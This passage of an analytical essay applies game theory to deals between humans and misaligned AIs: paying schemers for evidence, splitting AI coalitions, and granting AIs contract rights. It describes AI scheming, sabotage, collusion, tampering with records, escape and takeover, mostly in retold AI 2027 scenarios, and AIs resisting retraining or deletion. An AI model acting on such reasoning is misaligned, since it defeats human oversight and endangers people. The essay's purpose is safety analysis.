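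Developers could help by lying less to AIs. Finnveden, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton of the research organisation Forethought, has proposed that companies attach an "honest" tag to real situations, including genuine offers, and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. Stastny and colleagues suggest a similar marker that only the company can produce and that it never uses in a lie. The drawback is that some safety tests work only if the AI believes a false story.

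Even discussing a deal is risky for the AI, because it will normally forget the negotiation while the humans remember everything it said. A company could repeat the conversation a thousand times, find out what the AI would admit, and give it nothing in return. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that even a deal that went roughly to plan could be a bad bargain for an AI, because its developers might respond to its confession by modifying it or keeping it out of use.

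The company could reduce the risk by announcing a standing offer to reward any AI that later turns out to have cooperated. An AI could then take part without identifying itself as misaligned. But the company would learn less, since a schemer that quietly stopped scheming would provide no evidence that training had failed.

Humans also have to consider whether the AI will keep its promises. Suppose they think that, after accepting, the AI is only 50% likely to cooperate and will otherwise continue its sabotage. If they must reward it in either case, the largest offer worth making falls from 34% to about 21%. If they can judge its conduct later and reward it only if it cooperated, the limit stays at 34%. Judging later also gives the AI a reason to behave well while nobody can yet check its work, because it can't be sure what future tools will reveal.

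An AI that accepts an offer may not be able to commit its other copies to it. Current language models can behave differently when the wording of a request changes, and copies of an agent that wants only power would each want the payment for themselves. Pan thinks an AI only has to act as though it can make deals. This is most plausible when humans are buying evidence, because a single copy can reveal a hidden security hole in one conversation. But a promise not to take over would need to bind nearly all the copies for a long time.

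The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is a deal that both sides can complete at once. The AI reveals the security hole, humans confirm that it is real, and the AI immediately receives something it can use and they cannot take back. Stastny and colleagues expect most of the money to remain in escrow, but they favour immediate payment where an AI can show better behaviour right away, partly to build a record of kept promises. Immediate deals are least suitable for agents that want only power, because humans would have to give such an agent power it could use at once and keep permanently.

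### A small deal with a real model

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether offering Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a deal would stop it from lying to them. They gave it the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude accepted more than 75% of the time when they offered a deal, and they donated $4,000 on its behalf. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish.

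Nobody has shown that Claude 3 Opus was an early schemer, and it did not have to give up a chance of control to accept the offer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an early schemer would demand in return for such a deal. It does show that people inside a developer can make an offer and honour it, and the record of this may be in later AIs' training data.

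## An offer to several AI factions that could revolt together

An early scheming AI has to choose between humans, who can make it an offer now, and a successor that doesn't exist yet. Humans lose that advantage once several powerful AIs are running at the same time, because the AIs can also make each other offers. But if a revolt needs many members, humans can approach each of them, and one might be willing to betray the rest.

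The best-known accounts of such bargains are fiction. In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In both of its endings, an AI from the leading American company, OpenBrain, makes a secret deal with an AI from its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

### Two deals between an American and a Chinese AI

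In the first ending, OpenBrain sees signs that its AI is misaligned but keeps racing. By 2028 it relies on Agent-5, whose real aim is to make the world safe for its misaligned predecessor, Agent-4. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognizes this because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. The two have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries hand more control to AIs.

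In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Humans believe Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

With a merger like this, neither AI has to trust the other after the takeover, because neither remains as a separate party that could cheat. Agents that want only power would find a merger harder to accept, because each would have to give up its own power to something else.

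In the second ending, OpenBrain slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and eventually builds an aligned AI called Safer-4. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 behind the backs of its Chinese developers. It admits, in a way it could easily deny, that it doesn't care about China at all, and it asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree on these terms:

- Safer-4 gets the property rights to most of the resources in space, because it and the United States are the stronger side. DeepCent-2 gets the rest.
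- Safer-4 can do more or less as it likes with Earth, which matters little to DeepCent-2.
- If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for a few percent more of the resources.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design their own Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty whatever orders or retraining it later receives, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Once most chips run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. Consensus-1 also enforces a decoy peace treaty, which is the only one the public sees. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the decoy. A bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for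 years brings down the Chinese government around 2030.

In the second ending, a misaligned AI sides with one group of humans at the expense of another. The Americans could win its support because they had an aligned AI of similar ability to bargain for them and check the deal's enforcement. In the first ending, the humans had no such AI and never learned that there was any support to bargain for.

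The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published a follow-up in 2026 called *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In it, Agent-4 escapes from OpenBrain by letting Chinese hackers steal it, then allies with the Chinese AI, here called Deep-2. The third main AI, Elara-3, is aligned and works for the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of weapons in many countries but put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and they expect to fall behind if they wait. They therefore threaten Elara-3 with war and offer to leave Earth alone if it shares the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% for the United States and its allies.

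That is a lot for two AIs that would probably lose. In the story, the reason is that Elara-3 hates the destruction a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. In Fearon's terms, the AIs' chance of winning sets the bottom of the bargaining range at 10% or less, but the humans' fear of war sets the top. If Elara-3 valued space in proportion to its share, it would settle for 25% over a war it had a 90% chance of winning only if the harm from the war were at least as bad for it as losing 65% of space. Getting to keep Earth makes the deal somewhat better than this suggests.

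Elara-3 also bargains with its two opponents together and never tries to split them. An offer of 30% to Agent-4 alone would have given Agent-4 more than its 25% and could have left humans with up to 70%, if Deep-2 could not carry out the threat without Agent-4.

### Would one AI side with humans?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to the original scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo then started a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In that discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski took Buterin to accept the story, for the sake of argument, up to the point where the AI kills everyone, but to think that defensive technology could well stop it. Demski objected that AIs would build the defences, and that in the story all the best AIs belong to one coalition. They could fail to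 build the defences that mattered, or build poor versions.

Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. A commenter called GideonF doubted this, because one of three misaligned AIs might instead agree to help humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of all reachable resources in space. If a joint revolt has a 60% chance of success and would give the AI a third of the power, its expected share from revolting is 20%. It should then prefer the humans' offer if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that they will win and keep their promise.

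Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that humans cannot make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they can't enforce it or check that it is genuine. The AI would turn on them once they were no longer useful. They also couldn't ask the AI for tools to make it keep the deal, because it would sabotage the tools. Even a tool that came with a mathematical proof might exploit bugs in the software that checked the proof, or predictable mistakes in how people understood it.

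His objection applies more to an alliance with an AI than to a deal for proof of a plot. An AI that fights on the humans' side has to stay loyal after it has won, but once humans have the proof, they have what they bargained for. They would still have to deal with a misaligned superintelligence afterwards, though it would have fewer allies.

Elsewhere in the thread, the researcher Tom Davidson asked Finnveden why AIs would collude with each other instead of with some group of humans. He argued that a single faction that sided with humans could inform on all the others, and that humans can make their offers openly. Finnveden favoured offering deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were much smarter than humans, widely deployed and eager to acquire resources. They disagreed mainly about three things.

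Finnveden thought the AIs would probably find some way to talk to one another. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that they would at best communicate with each other as well as they already do with humans.

Finnveden thought it unlikely that humans would credibly offer AIs large percentages of all future resources. He added that anyone counting on such an offer should say so, because giving away that much would be a serious loss. Davidson replied that humans can rely on legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas AIs that plan a revolt are breaking the law and lying to seize power, so their partners have little reason to trust them. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after destroying the rule of law. An AI that values additional resources less as it gains more might not need a large share.

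**Judging accusations.** Finnveden argued that beyond some level of AI ability, humans would probably be unable to tell which factions were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. When Davidson asked, Finnveden confirmed that this assumed the failure of debate, a method in which AIs argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. An AI may know things that nobody else can check, and it can make arguments so long and complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Davidson thought some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. AIs might therefore use only plans that an informer would struggle to explain, but this would rule out some of their best options.

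Davidson concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that humans have the overall advantage as dealmakers. One reason for the uncertainty is that AIs might have ways of binding themselves that humans refuse to use or don't know about.

Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a large, credible offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. AIs might also bungle their deals with each other, but he expected developers to keep making AIs smarter until the AIs stopped bungling them. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making deals while humans might not, but he replied that only a few people, not all of humanity, would need to agree to pay what was offered.

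Finnveden expected that AIs would not rely on promises to trust one another after a takeover, but would make sure each kept some bargaining power. He would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone could show that this was very difficult. Davidson replied that humans could give an AI lasting bargaining power too. Finnveden thought they would probably need a government for that, because a few individuals could hardly give an AI weapons or legal rights that nobody would later take away. A large bitcoin wallet might be enough for an AI with strongly diminishing returns to resources.

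Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario in which humans win this way. The request is reasonable, because the argument so far shows only that an offer could work. In Kokotajlo's own story, humans already trust the AIs, so they see no reason to make an offer. But that trust is an authorial choice, so it isn't evidence of how trusting real humans would be.

### What one member costs

The commenters did not work out how the price of a defector depends on the number of AIs, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows that it matters a great deal. Suppose n equally strong AIs plan a revolt that needs every one of them and has a 60% chance of success. If they win, they take all the power and divide it equally, so each expects 0.6/n. If each sees a 50% chance that humans will keep their word, a promised share s is worth 0.5s. The lowest share an AI will accept is therefore:

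s = 0.6/(0.5n) = 1.2/n

| Number of AIs | Share each expects from the revolt | Promise that wins over one AI | Share left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Humans expect 40% if they make no deal, because the revolt fails 40% of the time. With two AIs, humans just break even if they win one over with an offer. With ten AIs they do far better, and with a hundred they keep nearly everything. GideonF's offer of 80% to one of three AIs is twice what is needed under these numbers.

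The AIs can't escape this by dividing the gains unequally. If one of ten gets more than a tenth, another has to get less, and humans can approach that one instead.

As in the earlier examples, the diminishing returns that Davidson mentions help humans only if AIs trust human promises enough. If the value of power to an AI is the square root of its share, the share that humans must offer one of ten AIs rises from 12% to 14.4% at 50% trust, but falls from 6.7% to 4.4% at 90% trust. An AI content with a tiny amount of power picks whichever side is more likely to provide it.

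### Revolts with members to spare

Humans can break up a large coalition with a small offer only if the revolt needs every member. If any six of the ten AIs are enough, humans have to persuade five to stay out, and each of those five can hold out for a better offer.

To see why, suppose four have already accepted. Six are left, so the next AI decides whether the revolt can happen. If only the AIs that take part share the gains, it would get a sixth of the power after a victory, not a tenth. It expects 0.6 × 1/6 = 10% from the revolt and asks humans for 20%. Each of the five can reason the same way, so together they ask for 100% of what humans have.

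| AIs the revolt needs, out of ten | AIs humans must buy | Price of each | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 9 | 2 | 13.3% | 27% |
| 8 | 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 7 | 4 | 17.1% | 69% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 100% |

Humans expect 40% without a deal, so giving up more than 60% would leave them worse off. They can therefore break up a revolt that has one or two more members than it needs, but not one that has three or four more. Even if the AIs were short-sighted and accepted offers one at a time, each considering only how many remained, humans would have to give up 77% to win over five of them.

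Whether a deal is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the AIs trust humans to pay. If the AIs fully believed human promises, buying five of them would cost 50%, and humans would gain from paying. The deal stops being worthwhile if the AIs think the chance of payment is below about 83%. But when a revolt needs all ten AIs, humans can afford to buy one even if it sees only a 10% chance of payment.

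### What an informer can do

An AI that stays out of the revolt removes only its own strength, but one that shows humans the plan might stop the revolt completely, even if the revolt could easily do without four of its members. Davidson's case for the human side depends on this.

But humans have to believe the informer and still be able to act. Suppose ten AIs plan a revolt that could succeed without the informer. Humans act on the accusation half the time, and reward the informer only when they act. Otherwise the revolt goes ahead and the informer gets nothing. The informer would then want 24% instead of 12%, and humans would expect 58%, still well above 40%. Humans would break even if they acted on only one accusation in five. With three AIs they would have to act on about two in three, and with a hundred AIs on only one in fifty.

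Finnveden's doubts about whether humans could judge accusations are therefore most serious when there are few factions, as in *AI 2027*. There, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and the Chinese suspect a trick. The Americans offer a set of tests that China can run itself. Older Chinese models build and run the tests and find nothing wrong. When the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have tampered with them, the talks make no progress.

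In the follow-up story, the American government asks two AIs to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to the most suspicious things Elara-3 has done. Human scientists can't tell for certain which AI is lying. Elara-3's accusation is still enough for the White House to shut Agent-4 down, because Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. By then, Chinese hackers already have a copy of Agent-4.

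Rewarding accusations would also attract false ones. An AI could accuse an honest rival, collect the reward and get the rival shut down. Rewarding only accusations that humans can confirm reduces this danger, but it also requires truthful informers to wait longer and trust humans more.

### How suspicion lowers the price

An AI considering a revolt also has to consider whether another member will inform first. If any member does, the revolt fails and those who stayed loyal to it get nothing. Suppose each member thinks there is a 5% chance that any other member will inform. With ten AIs, the chance that none of the other nine does is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. A place in the revolt is then worth 3.8% instead of 6%, and the offer needed to get a member to inform falls from 12% to 7.6%. If each member instead puts the chance at 20%, the offer needed falls to 1.6%. With a hundred AIs, a 5% chance reduces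 it from 1.2% to less than 0.01%.

The effect compounds because each AI knows that the others would also accept less. This makes it more likely that one of them will take the offer, so each AI becomes willing to accept even less. The AIs also have a reason to hurry, because humans have little use for a second informer with the same story. A public offer could therefore weaken a coalition even if no AI accepted it, as long as the AIs thought that one might.

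The offer could also have no effect. If all ten AIs are confident that nobody will inform, each still expects 6% from the revolt, and an offer of 10% won't tempt any of them. If they suspected each other slightly, the same offer would tempt all of them. The AIs would also try to reduce the risk of someone informing by telling members only what they needed to know, or by leaving out those they trusted least. Leaving members out would increase the offer needed to tempt those who remained.

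### Copies count once

Copies of one AI that share a goal bargain as a single faction, so the offer needed to recruit an informer isn't necessarily tiny, even if a company runs hundreds of thousands of copies. None of them gains by accepting an offer at the expense of the rest, because power in another copy's hands serves the shared goal just as well. With fifty copies of each of two models, n would be 2 rather than 100, and humans would have to offer 60% instead of 1.2%. With a single faction the formula gives 120%, which humans cannot offer.

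In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 wants, among other things, to preserve the power of the collective. Its copies share this goal, so they have no motive to inform on one another and would be hard to bribe. Humans still get useful evidence from them without offering them anything. The humans take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, keep them apart and ask them the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the research is too complicated for humans to understand, which is the simplest lie to agree on without talking. But they contradict one another when asked about the details, because they can't communicate to agree on a consistent story.

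If each of the hundred copies wanted power only for itself, humans would be bargaining with a hundred separate parties, and each would accept a small offer.

AIs from different companies might also form fewer factions than the number of companies suggests. Demski pointed out that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If this gave the AIs the same goals, they would not compete with one another even if the companies did. If the AIs were similar in other ways but each wanted power for itself, humans would still have many AIs to approach with an offer, though the AIs might predict one another more easily.

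### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks many AI safety researchers have given up on using AIs to check one another because they wrongly assume that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that communicate freely, see what the others do over many rounds, and can succeed even if some of them defect. Developers could create the opposite conditions by using many systems with different training and opposing tasks, limiting which ones can communicate with each other, and ensuring that one defector is enough to spoil a plot.

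Drexler proposes having several systems suggest answers to a question while others check those answers for mistakes or deception. Each system sees only what its task requires, and developers don't update it between questions, so it has no record of how the others behaved last time. It also doesn't need a clock, and not having one makes it harder to time a joint action. He argues that developers would want most of these features anyway, because they also improve the answers.

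Having many AIs and having a revolt that is sensitive to defectors are separate conditions, and the calculations above need both. A small offer can break up a group of ten AIs if all ten have to take part, but if six are enough, the offer needed can be too large to make. One of Drexler's commenters saw a similar pattern in politics, where authoritarian leaders keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle has more people to recruit for a coup. Drexler replied that possible defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that deliberate diversity could make AIs even less likely to stay united. The commenter accepted the point but thought there were examples on both sides.

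Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger from superintelligent AI, was not persuaded. He considers twenty AIs that are much smarter than the humans who set them against each other, and that would all do better by cooperating than by all defecting. He thinks it arrogant to expect humans to find an arrangement that makes these AIs defect. Each AI could model how the others are likely to think and cooperate if it found them cooperative enough. Humans couldn't join this arrangement, because they can't model the AIs well enough to know which of them would keep an agreement. If humans could do that, he added, they could safely negotiate with one AI and would not need twenty.

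Drexler replied that ruling out a promising approach requires something close to a proof. He claimed only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky did not expect a proof either way. He granted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, and asked what humans would do with them before someone built stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker AIs could help plan and build strong defences in advance, so that stronger AIs could achieve little whatever they planned.

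Other commenters argued about whether AIs with unrelated goals would have any reason to prefer each other to humans as partners. One thought they wouldn't, because each AI would eventually want everything and humans were just another possible partner. Another pointed out that two AIs might ally if humans could shut them both down. If they remove the humans and flip a coin for the universe, each has an even chance of getting it, whereas if humans shut them both down, neither gets anything. Humans could still offer one of the AIs a better deal than the coin flip.

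Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires each AI to turn down an offer that is better than its share of the revolt, or the coalition won't hold. Even if no AI suspects the others, one AI in ten that thought only of its own payoff would accept anything above 12%, which humans can easily offer.

It might do so if it expected the others to reason as it does and choose the same way. It would then be deciding whether all ten inform or none do. If all ten inform and humans reward one of them at random, a promise of 60% is worth only 0.5 × 60%/10 = 3% to each, half of what the revolt is worth. To match the revolt, humans would have to promise 120%, which is impossible and is the same amount they would have to promise a single faction. AIs that expect each other to choose the same way are as hard to divide as copies with shared goals, even if each wants power only for itself.

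So the disagreement depends a lot on how closely the AIs' choices are linked. Different training and separate tasks would weaken the link, and the similar methods and data that Demski describes would strengthen it. The disagreement also depends on what roles the AIs have. Drexler has in mind systems that answer questions in a setup designed by humans, who can control which messages pass between the systems. The AIs in Kokotajlo's story advise governments and run factories and armies, and DeepCent-2 may need only a few coded hints in its public writing to open negotiations. Once AIs have jobs like these, an informer may also come forward too late for humans to stop the others.

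## Contract and property rights as an offer to all AIs

To make a private offer, humans have to know which AI to approach, and an informer can come forward too late. Humans could instead use a law to make an offer to every AI at once, before any of them had joined a plot. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations, which aren't human and pursue their own goals, already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein favour the rights because they think humans would be safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or can suffer.

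The proposal is about future AIs that have roughly human abilities, have goals that conflict with those of humans, and can anticipate what humans will do. Such an AI might defeat humanity but could not be sure of succeeding. Humans can simply control a much weaker AI, and a much stronger one may need nothing from them.

### Why both sides attack under present law

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that owns it. The company can retrain or delete it, with the backing of the police and courts. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, it is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company wants to replace it. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is replaced, so it has reason to resist.

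In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and they ignore it by letting it pursue its goals. An attacker tries to disable the other side permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
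|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face another prisoner's dilemma, with much higher stakes, when each chooses whether to attack or ignore the other. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

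Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that striking first is an advantage and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

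### Why a right not to be harmed is too weak

Suppose the law forbade humans to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but still let them make it work for them all day. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans exploit it because they would get only 3,000 by ignoring it, so there is no war.

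This peace would be less safe if humans stopped exploiting the AI, because the AI could then get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by not attacking.

The peace also requires a total of more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could prevent a war.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe in such a right. Treating an AI better directly reduces what humans can extract from it, so the AI has reason to expect that humans will abolish the right once they have to give up a lot to keep it. If it expects that, both sides face the first game again.

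### How trade changes the payoffs

Trade can make both sides richer. Suppose a seller values an item at 1 and a buyer values it at 6. If the buyer pays 3, each ends up with 3, compared with 1 each without the trade. But if nobody enforces the bargain, either can cheat and get 5 while the other gets nothing, so sensible people won't trade. A court changes this by making the cheat pay damages. In the article's example, cheating then yields 2, less than the 3 from an honest trade.

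An AI could make the same sort of bargain, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. A court could enforce that contract, but not one in which the AI agreed never to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the case.

The AI needs property rights as well, or anyone could take its earnings. It also needs to be able to sue, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition as a warning, because it seized the assets of wealthy merchants and left foreigners afraid to do business with the rest. They think AIs probably don't need political rights such as the vote.

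Each trade earns each side only 3, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If humans trade, the AI now does best by trading too. But if humans attack, it still does best by attacking, so war remains a second equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, it can accept a chance of up to 83%. Rights therefore prevent war only if each side expects the other to respect them. Salib and Goldstein also describe law as a focal point, an obvious choice that helps people coordinate, which may better describe what rights could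 do here.

The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that peace required more trades, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The outcome depends on how much the two sides trade in a year. An AI that values each year 5% less than the one before needs gains of more than 250 a year, or 84 trades in this example. Billions of people and AIs could easily make that many trades, but an AI that expects its developers to break the law soon may not care about next year's trade.

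Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation also requires trade to have no known end. On a known last day, one more trade is worth 3 and an attack is worth up to 5,000, so each side would attack. Knowing this, each would want to attack the day before, and so on back to the first day. Salib and Goldstein also accept that if humans one day have nothing to offer, AIs will again do best by seizing what humans have.

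They think that day may be a long way off, even if AIs become better than humans at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either produce 100 units of research or repair 10 machines, while a human can either produce 1 unit of research or repair 2 machines. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each machine it repairs, while the human gives up only half a unit. Both gain if the AI trades the human 5 units of research for each repair.

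The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from humans. Religious violence is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence may not apply to AIs, which, unlike the people studied, might be able to copy themselves or double their abilities in a year.

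### Strength that is hard to measure and quick to change

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is especially concerned about rapid changes in ability. He starts from Fearon's model and argues that humans and AIs are unusually likely to miss a deal that would be better for both than war, because they will disagree about who would win and won't trust each other's promises.

It is hard to measure AI abilities in a way that would predict the outcome of a war. A system may answer 80% of a test's questions correctly, but nobody knows how to turn that score into a chance of victory. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and the weapons would be unfamiliar, since germs that kill people, for example, may do nothing to software. An AI's strategies come from training rather than from code its designers wrote, so the designers can't look them up, and the AI may behave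 differently in a new situation than it did in a test.

This uncertainty could cause a war only if the two sides made different guesses. Goldstein expects that they may analyse the evidence in very different ways. Many humans may also assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools, which amounts to believing that humans are certain to win, and they will then see no reason to bargain.

Even if the two sides agreed about their present strength, that strength might soon change. More data and computing power make AIs steadily better, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and AIs may help build better AIs. A side that expects to become weaker has reason to attack early, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps are especially dangerous, because two sides can sometimes adjust their bargain to a gradual shift.

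Some bargains would themselves shift power. If humans let AIs improve themselves, AIs become stronger, and if AIs accept an off switch, they become weaker. Compromise doesn't solve the problem, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power somewhat.

To make peace more likely, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and more trade between humans and AIs. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a recognisable border to respect. His support for trade conflicts with the limits on growth, because in his article with Salib the AI buys computing power, which helps make AIs stronger. A law could let AIs own money but restrict what they do with it, though this would make trade less attractive to them.

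### An AI that trades until it can win

The problem is worst with an agent that wants only power. Trade can make everyone richer, but it can't increase everyone's share of power. If the AI cares only about its share, humans lose whatever it gains, as with the right not to be harmed.

Suppose the AI starts with 5 of the world's 100 units of power, and trade adds 5 units a year to each side. After twenty years, the AI has 105 of 300 units. Humans have gone from 95 units to 195, so they are about twice as well off, but their share has fallen from 95% to 65%.

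Suppose also that the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 10% to 60% over the same period. At first it prefers to trade, because war would give it an expected share of 10% and peace would give it 35%. After twenty years, war would give it an expected share of 60%. Further trade on these terms would never raise its share above 50%, so it attacks.

The destruction of war would hardly deter such an agent, because the winner would still hold all the remaining power. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might keep trade attractive for longer by building a system that automatically destroys valuable resources after a takeover. This would work better against an AI that wanted the resources themselves than against one that only wanted a larger share than anyone else.

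Humans could foresee the attack. In this example their chance of winning falls by 50 percentage points, twice the shift at which the declining side in Powell's model chooses to fight at once. Rights meant to prevent a war could therefore give humans a reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs are less likely than it seems to use their rights to gain power and become more dangerous, because in the cases where the rights make any difference, the expected effect is good. They add that rights make punishment possible. An AI that expects deletion has nothing to lose, but courts can fine one that owns property, including for gathering too much power.

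The first point is convincing when the AI could already revolt. If war is the likely alternative, twenty years of trade are a clear gain, especially if humans spend them improving their defences. The point is much less convincing when the AI is still too weak to revolt and would become dangerous by trading, because humans can control such an AI without giving it anything.

The second point applies even to an AI that wants only power, because a fine can take power away. Suppose the AI would gain 5 units by exceeding a legal limit on computing power if undetected, and lose 20 if caught. It obeys if it thinks the chance of being caught is more than one in five. But fines work only while the authorities are stronger than the AI, so the limit has to apply well before the AI could win a war. In the example above, a limit that kept the AI's chance of winning below 35% would make peace the better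 choice permanently. Without such a limit, contract and property rights would probably only delay an attack by an AI that wants only power.

The value of human labour isn't enough to protect humans from a selfish AI that is sure of winning. If hiring humans adds 1 unit a year to what the AI produces, and the land and energy that humans use would add 10, the AI would take the land and energy.

### Different human players

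The analysis so far treats humanity as a single player. A 2025 draft extension of the model keeps one AI but varies who is on the human side and how much the two sides depend on each other. The payoffs are assumptions, and each pair lists the AI's payoff first.

| Human player | Both attack | Only the AI attacks | Only humans attack | Neither attacks | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, moderate dependence | 500, 500 | 4,000, 0 | 0, 3,000 | 3,500, 3,500 | War |
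| Humanity, deep dependence | 500, 500 | 3,000, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | War or peace |
| AI company, early | 200, 500 | 1,500, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | War or peace |
| AI company, later | 800, 800 | 5,000, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | War |
| National government | 700, 1,000 | 1,800, 400 | 200, 1,500 | 3,500, 3,500 | War or peace |

With moderate dependence, the AI helps run supply chains and power grids, while humans keep control of power stations and data centres. With deep dependence, the AI also needs human workers to repair and expand its data centres. An AI company has a further reason not to destroy its own AI, because a rival could then overtake the company. The government relies on its AI for defence and economic planning, and the AI relies on the government for electricity and equipment.

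In this table, peace is possible only if the AI gets less from a one-sided attack than from peace. A new AI that needs its company's computers and engineers gets 1,500 from such an attack and 4,000 from peace. Once the AI has other ways to survive, the attack is worth 5,000 and war becomes the only equilibrium. The company has the most to offer while the AI depends on it, but if the company can foresee the end of that dependence, it also has reason to shut the AI down before then.

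Economic ties don't guarantee peace, even where peace is an equilibrium. With deep economic dependence, humans should hold back from attacking if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80%, and the AI should hold back if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 67%.

In the last version of the game, besides attacking or ignoring the AI, the government can gradually give it more computing power and perhaps 15% of the seats in the legislature, while making sure that essential machines still need human maintenance. The AI can also make itself harder to remove by becoming useful to many people and keeping backups. If both sides choose these new options, each gets 4,800, the highest combined payoff in the game. The draft treats this as the only equilibrium, but under its own payoffs war is also an equilibrium, because neither side gains by being the only one to stop attacking.

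A seat in the legislature is closer than money to what an agent that seeks only power wants. The draft warns that an AI might use a minority of seats to weaken the rules that limit it, and that robots could make maintenance by humans unnecessary. It leaves games with three or four players for later work.

### Several AIs with something to lose

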